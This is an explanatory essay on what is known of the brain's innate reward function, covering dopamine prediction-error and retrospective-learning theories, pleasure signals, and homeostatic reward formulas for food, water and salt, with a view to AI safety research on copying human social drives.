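# The innate human reward function: what is known of it, and what depends on it for safe AI

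## What it would mean to know the brain's reward function

People and other animals learn partly by reinforcement, repeating what turned out well and dropping what turned out badly. They often have to learn what counts as good, as people do with money, but some of these values are innate. A baby finds pain bad and warmth good without being taught. The brain's innate reward function is the rule, however nerve cells implement it, that assigns these unlearned values to what happens to a person. It thereby determines what the rest of the brain learns to pursue.

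Nobody has written down a general formula for the brain's reward function, and some researchers doubt that a person has a single one. Neuroscientists can name many of the things it rewards, and they have traced parts of some of the circuits in mice, flies and songbirds. A few AI safety researchers hope to give machines something like the human social drives, but they would first have to know what those drives are.

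### What a reward function does

Reinforcement learning is easiest to see in a program that plays a board game. The programmer writes a rule that returns +1 when the program wins and −1 when it loses. The program plays thousands of games, at first more or less at random, and adjusts itself so that moves that tended to precede a +1 become more likely. Nobody tells it which moves are good. The rule takes a line or two of code, and the program learns its whole strategy from it. If the programmer swaps the signs and leaves the learning procedure unchanged, the program gets steadily better at losing. Losing to an opponent who is also trying to lose takes skill, so the program in effect becomes expert at a different game.

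Programmers have made this mistake in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, describes a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward during a language model's training. A flipped reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same error also flipped a second term, which concerns how far the model drifts from natural language. The result was what the paper calls "not gibberish but maximally bad output", natural language optimised for negative sentiment.

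An engineer who makes such a mistake can open the file and find the wrong sign. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) attributes animals' motivation to evolution over many generations rather than to a designer. Researchers have to infer an animal's reward function from behaviour, anatomy and recordings.

### Reward, value, pleasure and fitness

Reward is what an event is worth to the learner when it happens. Value, in the technical sense, is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use a small grid in which an agent loses 0.04 with every step and finds +1 at one exit and −1 at another. Take a square from which the agent makes two ordinary moves and then reaches the good exit. Standing there brings nothing good, yet the square's value is 1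 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92, if every move works as intended. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes the general case as a discounted sum of the rewards in a series. In symbols:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is a reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The distinction between reward and value matters for any attempt to infer the innate reward function from what people want. An adult's desire for a promotion is presumably mostly value, learned over decades from rewards that nobody observed. Dopamine neurons, the brain's best-known reward cells, signal the reward prediction error rather than reward itself. This error is the difference between the reward obtained or newly expected and the reward previously expected.

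Learning from reward may not require feeling pleasure. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, a long review based mainly on recordings from single neurons in monkeys, gives rewards three functions: they produce learning, attract approach and choice, and evoke positive emotions. He thinks pleasure is enough to make something a reward but may not be necessary. His example is a laboratory monkey that gets hundreds of 0.1-millilitre drops of water in a morning and is unlikely to feel a rush of pleasure at each one. In *Reward*, a shorter encyclopedia entry, Schultz (2015) adds the example of a parent who gets up for a crying baby for the fifth time, at five in the morning. Getting up doesn't correct a bodily imbalance and isn't pleasant, but the urge to do it seems innate.

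Schultz is guessing at what the monkey feels, and he says himself that pleasure in animals is hard to measure, because heart rate and pupil size change with many different emotions. He also thinks pleasure is the main reason most rewards are rewarding. So the examples establish that reward and pleasure are separate ideas, but it is much less clear how often one occurs without the other in practice.

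Finally, evolutionary fitness explains why animals have a reward function, but not what it rewards. Adam Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that a reward for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to teach an animal anything, because by then it would be dead or failing to mate. Natural selection instead favoured more immediate rewards, for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. These track fitness only roughly, and the match can fail when surroundings change. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, mentions obesity, which some researchers blame on a reward for food that never quite switches off, combined with a constant supply of very palatable food. Someone who knew only that evolution shapes animals to propagate their genes could not have worked out how strong that reward is or that it fails to switch off.

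### Why a list of rewards is not enough

A primary reward reinforces behavior without having been learned, while a secondary reward does so because of what someone has learned about it. Either kind can be social or non-social. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* gives touch and food as examples of primary rewards, and a thumbs-up on Facebook and money as examples of secondary ones. Schultz uses "primary" differently, for rewards that serve bodily balance or reproduction, and remarks that most of these, including foods, are learned.

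Lists of primary (unlearned) rewards already exist. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) has a table of nearly fifty entries, each marked as a reward or a punisher. Sweet taste is a reward when the body is short of energy, and salty taste is a reward when it is short of salt. Bitter taste, pain and the crying of an infant are punishers. The table also includes smiles, grooming, play, sleep, novelty, kindness to relatives, reputation, control over one's actions and solving intellectual problems. Rolls thinks there may be about 100 in total, each specified by different genes.

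This is a good description of what moves people, but it is far from a function, and its entries differ greatly in kind. The tongue has receptors for salt, but no sense organ detects reputation, which is a fact about other people's opinions. The table's explanation for flowers, given with a question mark, is that they may signal fruit later in the season. Schultz's own catalogue lists reading books and visiting art exhibitions as "intrinsic" rewards, which need no pairing with anything else to become rewarding. But books did not exist when the relevant genes evolved, so whatever is innate must be something more general that books happen to trigger, and the catalogue does not identify it.

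The line between innate and learned is uncertain even for food. Rolls lists sweet and umami tastes as unlearned. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* treats the sensing of calories and fat inside the body as the primary component of food reward, and the reward from food in the mouth as secondary, presumably learned by association. An animal that likes sugar would look much the same on either view.

The lists also give no quantities, such as how much sweetness would make up for a given amount of pain, or how either trades off against an hour of company. A learner that has to choose between them needs some such exchange rate, whether or not the brain stores it as a single number.

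### Four questions

The reward function in the board-game program takes any final position and returns a number. Knowing the brain's reward function would mean being able to do something similar for a person in a given bodily state, and knowing how the brain does it. For any particular reward, that means answering four questions.

1. What triggers it? The eye has receptors for light, but, as Schultz stresses, no receptor responds to reward as such. The nearest things are receptors in the brain, gut and liver for glucose, fatty acids, temperature, oxygen and the filling of the intestine, and these detect only physical facts. An experimenter who studies thirst can start from cells of this sort. One who studies friendship has no obvious place to start.

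2. How does the brain compute its size, and how does the state of the body enter? The entry for salt already shows that the event alone does not fix the reward. Water loses its reward once thirst is gone, while food keeps some of its own, possibly because the body can store fat and has no good way to store water. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that primary reward has many components and that reward functions change over a lifetime, so that a formula correct for an infant might be wrong for the same person at forty.

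3. Which signal carries it, and to which learning circuit? A reward teaches nothing until it changes connections between neurons somewhere. One overall signal might go everywhere, or separate signals for food, pain and company might each train a different part of the brain. These would be different reward functions even if they agreed on every item in Rolls's table.

4. How do genes build the circuit? Genes guide the growth of cells and their wiring, and somewhere in that process a preference for, say, faces has to come about in an animal that has never seen one.

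By this standard, a single reward, such as relief from thirst, counts as known once all four questions have answers. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey from late 2024, describes the pathways for food as relatively well characterised, partly because they are targets for obesity drugs, and those for affection, social recognition and parental care as poorly understood. It finds a "surprisingly sparse literature" on how the brain codes intrinsic rewards of any kind, and lists the lack of tools for tracing the path from genes to reward circuits as a separate obstacle. The survey argues for more of this research, so it may dwell on the gaps, but its explanation for them is persuasive. Much of the work on reward in living human brains uses gambling games and similar laboratory tasks, each designed to isolate one mechanism. Several of these pay out in money, a secondary reward, so researchers can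 learn a good deal from them about how people learn from reward but rather little about what was rewarding in the first place.

### Where in the brain to look

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates the body's internal state and controls innate behaviours such as feeding. It also activates the ventral tegmental area, a group of dopamine-producing cells at the top of the brainstem, as *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes. Bursts of dopamine from these cells drive trial-and-error learning in the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, the largest of which is the striatum.

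The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, lies above these. According to Rolls, its orbitofrontal part, just over the eyes, represents how much an outcome is worth, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps in learning which actions obtain that outcome. The amygdala contains neurons that respond to rewards and to signs of them, though researchers long studied it mainly for its role in fear. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, also learns.

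It is not settled where dopamine cells get their information about reward. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* emphasises the hypothalamus, while Rolls thinks the input probably comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. Both could be partly right, since dopamine cells receive input from more than 30 brain areas, according to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017). Brain imaging gives slight support to the hypothalamus for innate rewards. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* reports that a region of the frontal cortex responds in anticipation of both primary and secondary rewards, while primary rewards also activate hypothalamic regions. But imaging doesn't show what the cells in those regions compute.

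Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler division of the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces little of use at birth and builds its model of the world, its plans and its predictions from experience. The steering subsystem runs on rules that the genome mostly fixes, and it supplies the rewards and other training signals. It also has crude senses of its own. For example, the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Byrnes estimates that roughly 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. If he is right, anyone looking for the innate reward function can concentrate on the remaining few per cent, where he expects to find fairly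 simple circuits.

This is a hypothesis, and parts of it are contested. Marblestone, who finds it persuasive and cites a count of cell types in the mouse brain in its favour, still calls it "far from validated in its details" in his Asterisk essay. It is hard to reconcile with Rolls's view that reward information reaches the dopamine cells from the cortex, since on Byrnes's account the cortex is the part that has to be taught. The theory must also explain how innate circuits come to respond to learned ideas. A scientist who blunders in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, presumably because something innate delivers a punishment. Yet fixed circuits in the hypothalamus cannot contain the concept of an admired colleague, which her cortex learned over years. Byrnes proposes a mechanism to connect the two, without which the theory would cover hunger and pain but hardly any of the social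 motives that make the human reward function interesting to copy.

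## What dopamine neurons signal

If the brain computes how good each event is, the result has to reach the cells that drive learning in the rest of the brain. For rewards, the best candidates are the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Neuroscientists have recorded from them for about forty years, with unusually clear results. But these neurons mostly signal prediction errors, and the predictions are learned, so the recordings are a poor guide to the innate reward function.

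### A light, a lever and some juice

Researchers had tied dopamine to reward before anyone had a good theory of what dopamine neurons compute. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, list evidence for this link. Cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effects. Rats with an electrode in the right place press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways, and often prefer this to food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet.

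Recordings from single cells in awake monkeys were more informative. When a monkey touched a morsel of apple or got a little fruit juice in its mouth, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst, which was the same for apple and juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth produced no such burst.

Training changed when the dopamine neurons fired even though the reward stayed the same, so they were not simply signalling reward. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get juice. In the early trials, the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

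When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, its dopamine neurons fired well below their background rate at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so something in the brain was keeping track of when the juice was due.

Behavioural experiments had already suggested that learning depends on surprise. Suppose a rat learns that a light precedes food, and the experimenter then adds a sound that always accompanies the light. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, and the usual explanation is that the light already predicts the food completely, leaving the sound nothing to predict.

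### The prediction error

Schultz and colleagues saw that the monkeys' neurons behaved like a quantity in temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. At every moment the learner uses its estimates of value, V, to compute an error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the learner's current estimate, V(next) is its estimate one step later, and r and γ are the reward and the discount, as in the formula for value. The learner adjusts V(now) in the direction of the error, so that the error is smaller the next time the same events occur. It can check each estimate against the next one, so it doesn't have to wait until the end of a trial to learn.

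Take juice with a reward of 1, and set γ to 1 so that delay makes no difference. Assume also that the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so that it expects nothing beforehand. The formula then gives these values:

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning: light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before learning: juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After learning: light | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
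| After learning: juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning: no juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A burst corresponds to +1, the background rate to 0 and the dip to −1, and the table matches the recordings row by row. Schultz and colleagues also simulated the stages in between, with one cue at time step 10, another at step 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. Over repeated trials, the error moved from the reward to the first cue rather than staying at the second, because the first cue had come to predict the second. When they left out the reward on one trial, the error turned sharply negative at step 60.

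The formula needs r as an input. The 1997 paper lists four things a brain would need to compute the error: access to a measure of reward value, a signal for how the prediction is changing, somewhere to add the two together, and connections that carry the result to the places where predictions form. In the paper's circuit diagram, r arrives at the dopamine cells from elsewhere. In the simulation, the programmers set it to 1.

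That is a reasonable way to build a theory of learning, but the theory could be entirely right without explaining why juice is worth 1 and salt water is not. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), a news article on the latest support for the theory, the Princeton theorist Nathaniel Daw says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

The signal is also a single number, with no label for the kind of reward. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal learning from this number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They supposed that other structures must distinguish between rewards, but without providing especially good teaching signals. If so, even excellent recordings from dopamine neurons would miss much of what we want to know about the innate reward function.

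### Working back to the reward

It might still seem possible to measure the error and solve for the reward. Rearranging the formula gives:

r = error + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose a dopamine recording shows an error of 0.3 when an animal receives a reward, and the animal expects nothing further, so V(next) is 0. The reward was worth 1.0 if the animal had expected 0.7, but only 0.5 if it had expected 0.2. The same burst can therefore follow two rewards, one worth twice as much as the other. A perfectly predicted reward gives an error of zero, whatever its size.

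More recordings of the same kind would not help, because each adds another unknown expectation. The expectation depends on everything the animal has learned about its surroundings, which is what someone looking for the innate part wants to remove.

Experimenters can get around this by controlling what the animal expects. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* does so with gambles on juice. One gamble gave 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres with equal chances, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2. Both average 0.65 millilitres, but the animals' choices implied that they valued the gamble with the wider spread more. The researchers trained temporal difference models on the dopamine responses to the four outcomes, and the models also learned a higher value for that gamble. So the responses reflected how much the animal valued the juice, and not just the amount.

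This is about as close as dopamine recordings come to measuring a reward function. It covers one kind of reward, over a range of about a millilitre, in animals that had learned the odds. It is a good check on the theory because it recovers a scale already inferred from the animals' choices. Nobody could run the same procedure on friendship, which has no known odds and no comparable unit of quantity.

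Researchers should also be able to measure r in an animal that has never received a reward in the laboratory. The animal has no reason to expect one, so V is 0 and its first dopamine response should equal r. The experiment is easy to do with sugar, and its result started the most serious dispute about dopamine in years.

### Learning backwards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, gave drops of sugar solution to mice that had never taken part in an experiment. The drops came at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The researchers chose to measure dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there. According to the prediction-error theory, the response should have been largest for the first drops and declined slightly as the mice came to expect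 sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse and levelled off at a high value. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so a slowly acquired taste for sugar does not explain the growth.

The group, led by Vijay Mohan Namboodiri at the University of California, San Francisco, proposes that when something important happens, the brain looks back to work out what came before it. In the standard theory, an animal instead estimates how often reward follows a cue. The group's theory is called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor").

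The calculation starts by comparing how often a cue preceded reward with how often it would have done so by chance. If the cue came before reward more than chance would explain, it may be a cause. Bayes' rule then turns the backward association into a forward prediction:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a bell rings in ten of a day's 100 equal periods, and food comes in five of those ten and at no other time, then the bell accompanies the food every time and P(cue | reward) is 1. The forward prediction, P(reward | cue), is 1 × 0.05 / 0.10, or one half. Meaningful events are rarer than cues, so an animal that looks back for causes only when a meaningful event occurs has much less to keep track of. In this account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

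Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests designed so that the two theories predicted different, often opposite, results. For the random sugar drops, the prediction-error theory predicts a larger response after a short gap, because sugar that comes early is a better surprise than sugar that comes late. But the responses were larger after long gaps, and remained so for more than 800 drops.

Other tests used a tone followed by sugar three seconds later. When the researchers lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon adjusted the timing of their licking. Discounting should have lowered the tone's value, but the dopamine response to it did not change significantly. When the sugar stopped altogether, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but the dopamine response to it remained positive well afterwards. The backward account can explain this because it holds that animals learn by looking back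 from a reward to what preceded it, so the old association survives when rewards stop.

Perhaps the most direct test used two cues in sequence before the sugar. The researchers suppressed the mice's dopamine cells from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Every mouse still learned, but a simulation of the prediction-error theory learned nothing under these conditions, because the signal that should have passed value back to the first cue was missing.

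Taken at face value, these results count heavily against the prediction-error theory, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge one weak point. The formula calculates errors from the value of the learner's current situation, or state, and a theorist has to decide what a mouse treats as a state. Waiting for sugar could be one state or a series of states, one for each second, and different choices give different predictions. Jeong and colleagues tested the conventional choices but could not rule out all others. They count this flexibility against the theory, because a theory whose states can always be redefined is currently unfalsifiable.

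### The defence

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues addressed the challenge with an experiment at Harvard. They first trained 30 mice on two odours. Odour A came in 40 per cent of trials and was followed by water three times out of four. Odour B came in 20 per cent of trials and was never followed by water. The remaining trials were blank.

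Some of the mice then began to get water in three quarters of the blank trials, without warning. Another group got the same extra water, but only after a third odour, C. In both groups, the chance of water after odour A stayed at 0.75, while the chance of water without it rose from 0 to 0.5. The difference between these chances, which is the simplest measure of how well odour A predicts water, therefore fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. Odour A also preceded half of all the rewards in both groups, so looking back from rewards to the odours before them doesn't separate the groups either.

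The two groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice that got water without warning licked less at odour A and their dopamine response to it shrank, while mice that got the announced water kept licking as before and their dopamine response fell much less. The dopamine recordings come from only eight mice in one group and five in the other, but the difference is clear and the licking shows the same pattern.

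The prediction-error formula explains this by what the mouse expects just before the odour. No water arrives with the odour, so the error there is γV(next) − V(now), the increase over what the mouse already expected. Suppose the odour raises expected reward from 0.1 to 0.7, giving an error of 0.6. If unannounced water raises the expectation during the wait to 0.4, the same odour gives an error of only 0.3. When odour C announces the extra water, the mouse expects less during the wait, because if it has smelled nothing, it knows that water is not about to arrive.

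Qian and colleagues acknowledge how much this result depended on the states they chose for the model. A model with no states for the wait predicted no change in either group. One with perfect timing throughout the wait predicted a fall in both. One that treated the wait as a single state produced the right pattern, but only with heavier discounting than other experiments support. The best model had an early and a late waiting state, with the mouse growing steadily more confident that it was in the late one.

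A sceptic could fairly object that this is just what Jeong and colleagues criticised. Qian and colleagues have a good partial answer. They trained small neural networks, with no more than 50 units, only on the sequence of odours and water, using prediction errors as the only feedback. The networks reproduced the results and developed internal states much like those of the best model. So a learner of this kind can find suitable states without a theorist's help, at least in this task. Still, nobody can predict which states a mouse will use.

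*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from 2026, defends the backward theory by suggesting that the mice may have grouped odours A and C together, since both came before the same water. If so, every cued reward still followed the same kind of cue, and looking backwards from the reward would leave the association largely intact. This is plausible, and Qian's own networks also treated the two odours almost identically. But the assumption was added after the result was known, and backward theorists criticise their opponents for adding assumptions in this way.

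*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 paper, reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is directly proportional to the time between rewards. They therefore learn the same amount in an hour of training whether it contains many rewards or few. Under ordinary prediction-error models, more rewards in the same hour should produce more learning. The backward theory explains why learning per reward is proportional to the gap.

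On the other side, Mesa describes unpublished work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also ran the odour experiment. The team paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of with water. D1 medium spiny neurons, a class of neurons in the striatum, came to respond to the odour. When the team stimulated those neurons, the dopamine cells fired a burst and then went quiet after a short delay. In effect, the circuit subtracted the immediately preceding input from the present one, which is roughly the γV(next) − V(now) part of the formula. It did this even in untrained mice, so the subtraction seems to be built in.

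Namboodiri told Mesa that the finding doesn't completely rule out his theory, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. For the innate reward function, it matters more that the experiment found a circuit for the two V terms but supplied the r by artificial stimulation. Because it began at the dopamine fibres, it cannot show how the brain determines that water is rewarding.

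Neuroscientists still disagree about the prediction-error theory of dopamine. In 2026, ahead of a meeting of the Dopamine Society in Seville, the Argentine news outlet Infobae summarised a report on the dispute in the journal Nature. Mark Humphries of the University of Nottingham thinks the theory can no longer explain all the data and has split into so many versions that it is hard to refute. Geoffrey Schoenbaum, who organised the session on the theory's future, thinks it is becoming outdated. But David Redish of the University of Minnesota is wary of abandoning it entirely, and Kauê Costa, who finds it insufficient, warns that anyone who attacks the dominant model needs to be right.

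Gershman, Assad and colleagues, who defend the prediction-error theory, also call its original version "probably too simple" in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024). They list three findings the original theory has trouble explaining: dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sensations and movements, and influences which action the animal chooses. They think a more general idea of prediction error can explain much of this.

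The outcome of this heated debate matters less for understanding the innate reward function than it might seem, because the backward theory also takes reward as given. Jeong and colleagues start from the premise that some stimuli are innately meaningful. In their model of the random sugar drops, the dopamine response settles at about the "incentive value" of sugar, a number that the theory also does not derive.

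The theories differ over how to measure r from a recording, so two laboratories could get different values for the same sugar from the same recording. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the best measure of r is the response to a mouse's first drop of sugar. If the backward theory is right, that first response is far too small, and researchers should wait until the response has stopped growing before they measure r.

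### Dopamine without reward

Some dopamine signals seem to have little to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to choose a movement based on a sound. In the tail (rear) of the striatum, dopamine tracked how far a mouse's action departed from what its past behaviour predicted. If a mouse is 90 per cent likely to go left, going left produces a small prediction error and going right produces a large one.

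A signal like this strengthens whatever the animal does in a given situation, good or bad. It could not teach a mouse which response earns water on its own, but together with reward prediction errors it can turn a response that has repeatedly been rewarded into a habit. The signal's formula has no reward term, so someone looking for rewards in recordings from the tail of the striatum would find the mouse's habits instead.

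Brown and colleagues at Boston University described a further dopamine signal, concerning direction, in Nature in 2026. Technology Networks carries the university's account of the work, *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*. The researchers measured dopamine across the whole striatum in mice that saw visual cues. Besides the familiar response to a cue's value, they found a signal that rose when a mouse moved towards its goal and fell when it moved away, with larger changes at higher speeds. They call it a trajectory error. The two signals overlap in space but vary along different directions through the striatum, and they occur at different moments, which may be how the brain keeps them apart. The team does not yet know whether the trajectory signal contributes to learning or only to steering at the time.

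Dopamine also tracks surprises about things that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues used a task in which rats first learn that one neutral cue precedes another, and only later learn that one of the cues leads to reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' prediction errors in both stages, including the first, which had no rewards.

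An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers artificially triggered dopamine bursts while rats were learning about cues. If the bursts signaled unexpected value, the rats should have come to value the cue that preceded them, but they did not. Instead, they learned to associate the cue with whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue. This suggests that a dopamine burst can help an animal learn which events go together without making any of them seem good.

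Novelty is harder to classify. In experiments in the 1990s, monkeys showed dopamine bursts to new things that made them look round, usually for only a few presentations. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) reported the same pattern in mice, where new but neutral cues evoked dopamine release that faded to baseline with repetition. This fading response fits two explanations. Novelty may be an innate reward, as in Rolls's list, and belong in r. Or the release may mark something as worth attending to, regardless of how good it is.

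Responses to threat are the hardest to explain. The monkeys' dopamine cells did not fire in bursts in response to air puffs or salt water. But Erin Calipari, a pharmacologist at Vanderbilt University and one of the researchers on the novelty study, has found that stressful events trigger dopamine release in mice. Infobae reports that she met resistance when she published this finding. The results may not conflict, because the species differ and the monkey experiments recorded cells firing in the midbrain, while the mouse experiments measured dopamine release at particular places in the striatum.

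But if dopamine rises for shocks as well as sugar in some parts of the brain, a rise there doesn't even show whether an event was good or bad. This fits the backward theory well, because an animal has as much reason to learn what causes pain as what causes food. However, it makes the reward function harder to recover, because whether a reward is positive or negative matters at least as much as its size.

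Some dopamine signals follow the value of what happens, but only in some regions and at some moments, so dopamine as a whole can't be called the reward signal. The nucleus accumbens still looks like the best place to find dopamine that follows value. Researchers need to know which signal they have recorded before they can conclude anything about reward.

### Wanting and liking

Newspapers and social media describe dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. University of Michigan's *The good rush* traces the idea to early experiments, first in rodents and later in people, which found that the dopamine system was active when the subjects encountered a reward. This was a natural inference, since food, sex, drugs and social contact all trigger dopamine release and can all feel good.

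Kent Berridge, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Michigan, has done most to undermine the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. He separates wanting, which is being drawn to a reward or a sign of it, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. His best-known evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. They stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by hand. But when sugar solution reached their tongues, they licked their lips just as other rats do. Apparently they still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Addiction may be the reverse, with someone craving a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

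Rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways, but if Berridge is right, this is weak evidence that they feel pleasure, because wanting alone could make them keep pressing. This fits Schultz's suggestion that a reward need not give pleasure. The prediction-error formula defines the reward, r, only by its role in learning, so even a perfect measure of pleasure might not measure what trains the brain.

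Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids than on dopamine. *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence from rodents. When something tastes good, the animals relax their faces and move their tongues rhythmically. Tiny injections of opioid-like drugs at certain "hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and a few connected regions increase these reactions, and injections at neighbouring "coldspots" suppress them. The hotspots take up only about a tenth of the deep structures that contain them, so ordinary brain imaging blurs them together with tissue that does other things. The evidence in people is less consistent, and some studies suggest that blocking opioids reduces motivation more than pleasure.

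Kragel and colleagues tried to avoid the blurring by looking for a pattern spread over many regions. They combined 28 imaging studies with 494 participants in total. Ten of the studies aimed to produce pleasure with music, pictures of food, erotic images, the prospect of money or social stimuli. The other 18 involved experiences that were emotionally striking but not pleasant. The researchers trained a statistical model to distinguish the two groups of studies using activity in regions that contain hotspots and regions connected to them.

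The researchers then tested the model on new people. Thirteen volunteers drank a pleasant drink and a neutral one. Given one response to each, the model would score the pleasant drink higher about 80 per cent of the time, though with so few people the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In 24 people who chose captions for cartoons, the model separated funny captions from plain descriptions about as well, and the statistical evidence was stronger. In a further test on 19 people, naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, weakened the pattern.

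A joke and a soft drink produce some of the same pattern, which is evidence for a shared form of pleasure in the brain. It is less certain that the pattern separates pleasure from the other things that go with reward. Kragel and colleagues tested this with money, reasoning that the payments in those experiments differed in value but hardly in how much people enjoyed them. But two of the ten studies used to train the model to recognize pleasure had involved the prospect of money, so the distinction between a pleasant payment and a merely valuable one depends on the details of each experiment. The model also starts from experiences that people already find pleasant, so it can help detect that someone is enjoying a drink but does not identify what about the drink, or the state of the drinker's body, makes it enjoyable.

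## How bodily need sets the reward of food, water and salt

Most people dislike the taste of seawater, but it becomes rewarding to someone whose body is short of sodium. Warmth is likewise pleasant to someone who is cold. Psychologists call this dependence on bodily need alliesthesia (*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, 2018). Theorists have written a formula for the reward of food, water and salt that takes the state of the body into account, and experimenters have found many of the cells that could supply its terms. This is probably the best-understood part of the innate reward function.

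### Reward as a fall in drive

Theories of dopamine take the reward, r, as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to derive it from the needs of the body. They revive an idea of the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. The body has set points for temperature, glucose, water and so on. Drive measures how far the body is from them, and an event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

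r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the state of the body, K is what the food or drink adds to it, and D is the drive. Suppose there is only one need, for food, and the drive is the square of the deficit. The same 4 units of food then have very different values:

| Deficit before | Drive before | Deficit after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
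| 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 | −16 |

A surplus (a negative deficit) also counts as drive, so food becomes a punishment for an animal that does not need it.

When an animal has several needs, Keramati and Gutkin calculate its drive by raising each deficit to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need gives the same numbers as the table, but a second need changes them. For an animal with a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 10, eating 4 units of food reduces drive from √(10⁴ + 10⁴), or about 141, to √(6⁴ + 10⁴), or about 106. The food's reward is therefore about 35, compared with 64 if the animal were not thirsty. Animals show this kind of competition between needs. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If anyone knew the right values of n and m, a formula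 like this would show how much each primary reward is worth relative to the others, which lists of primary rewards leave out.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts later rewards. If time passes in steps, the proof is short. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted rewards add up to:

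Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by lowering the drives that follow. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the first drive and the last. An animal would then have no reason to prefer eating now to nearly starving first, since the eventual meal would make up for the whole loss.

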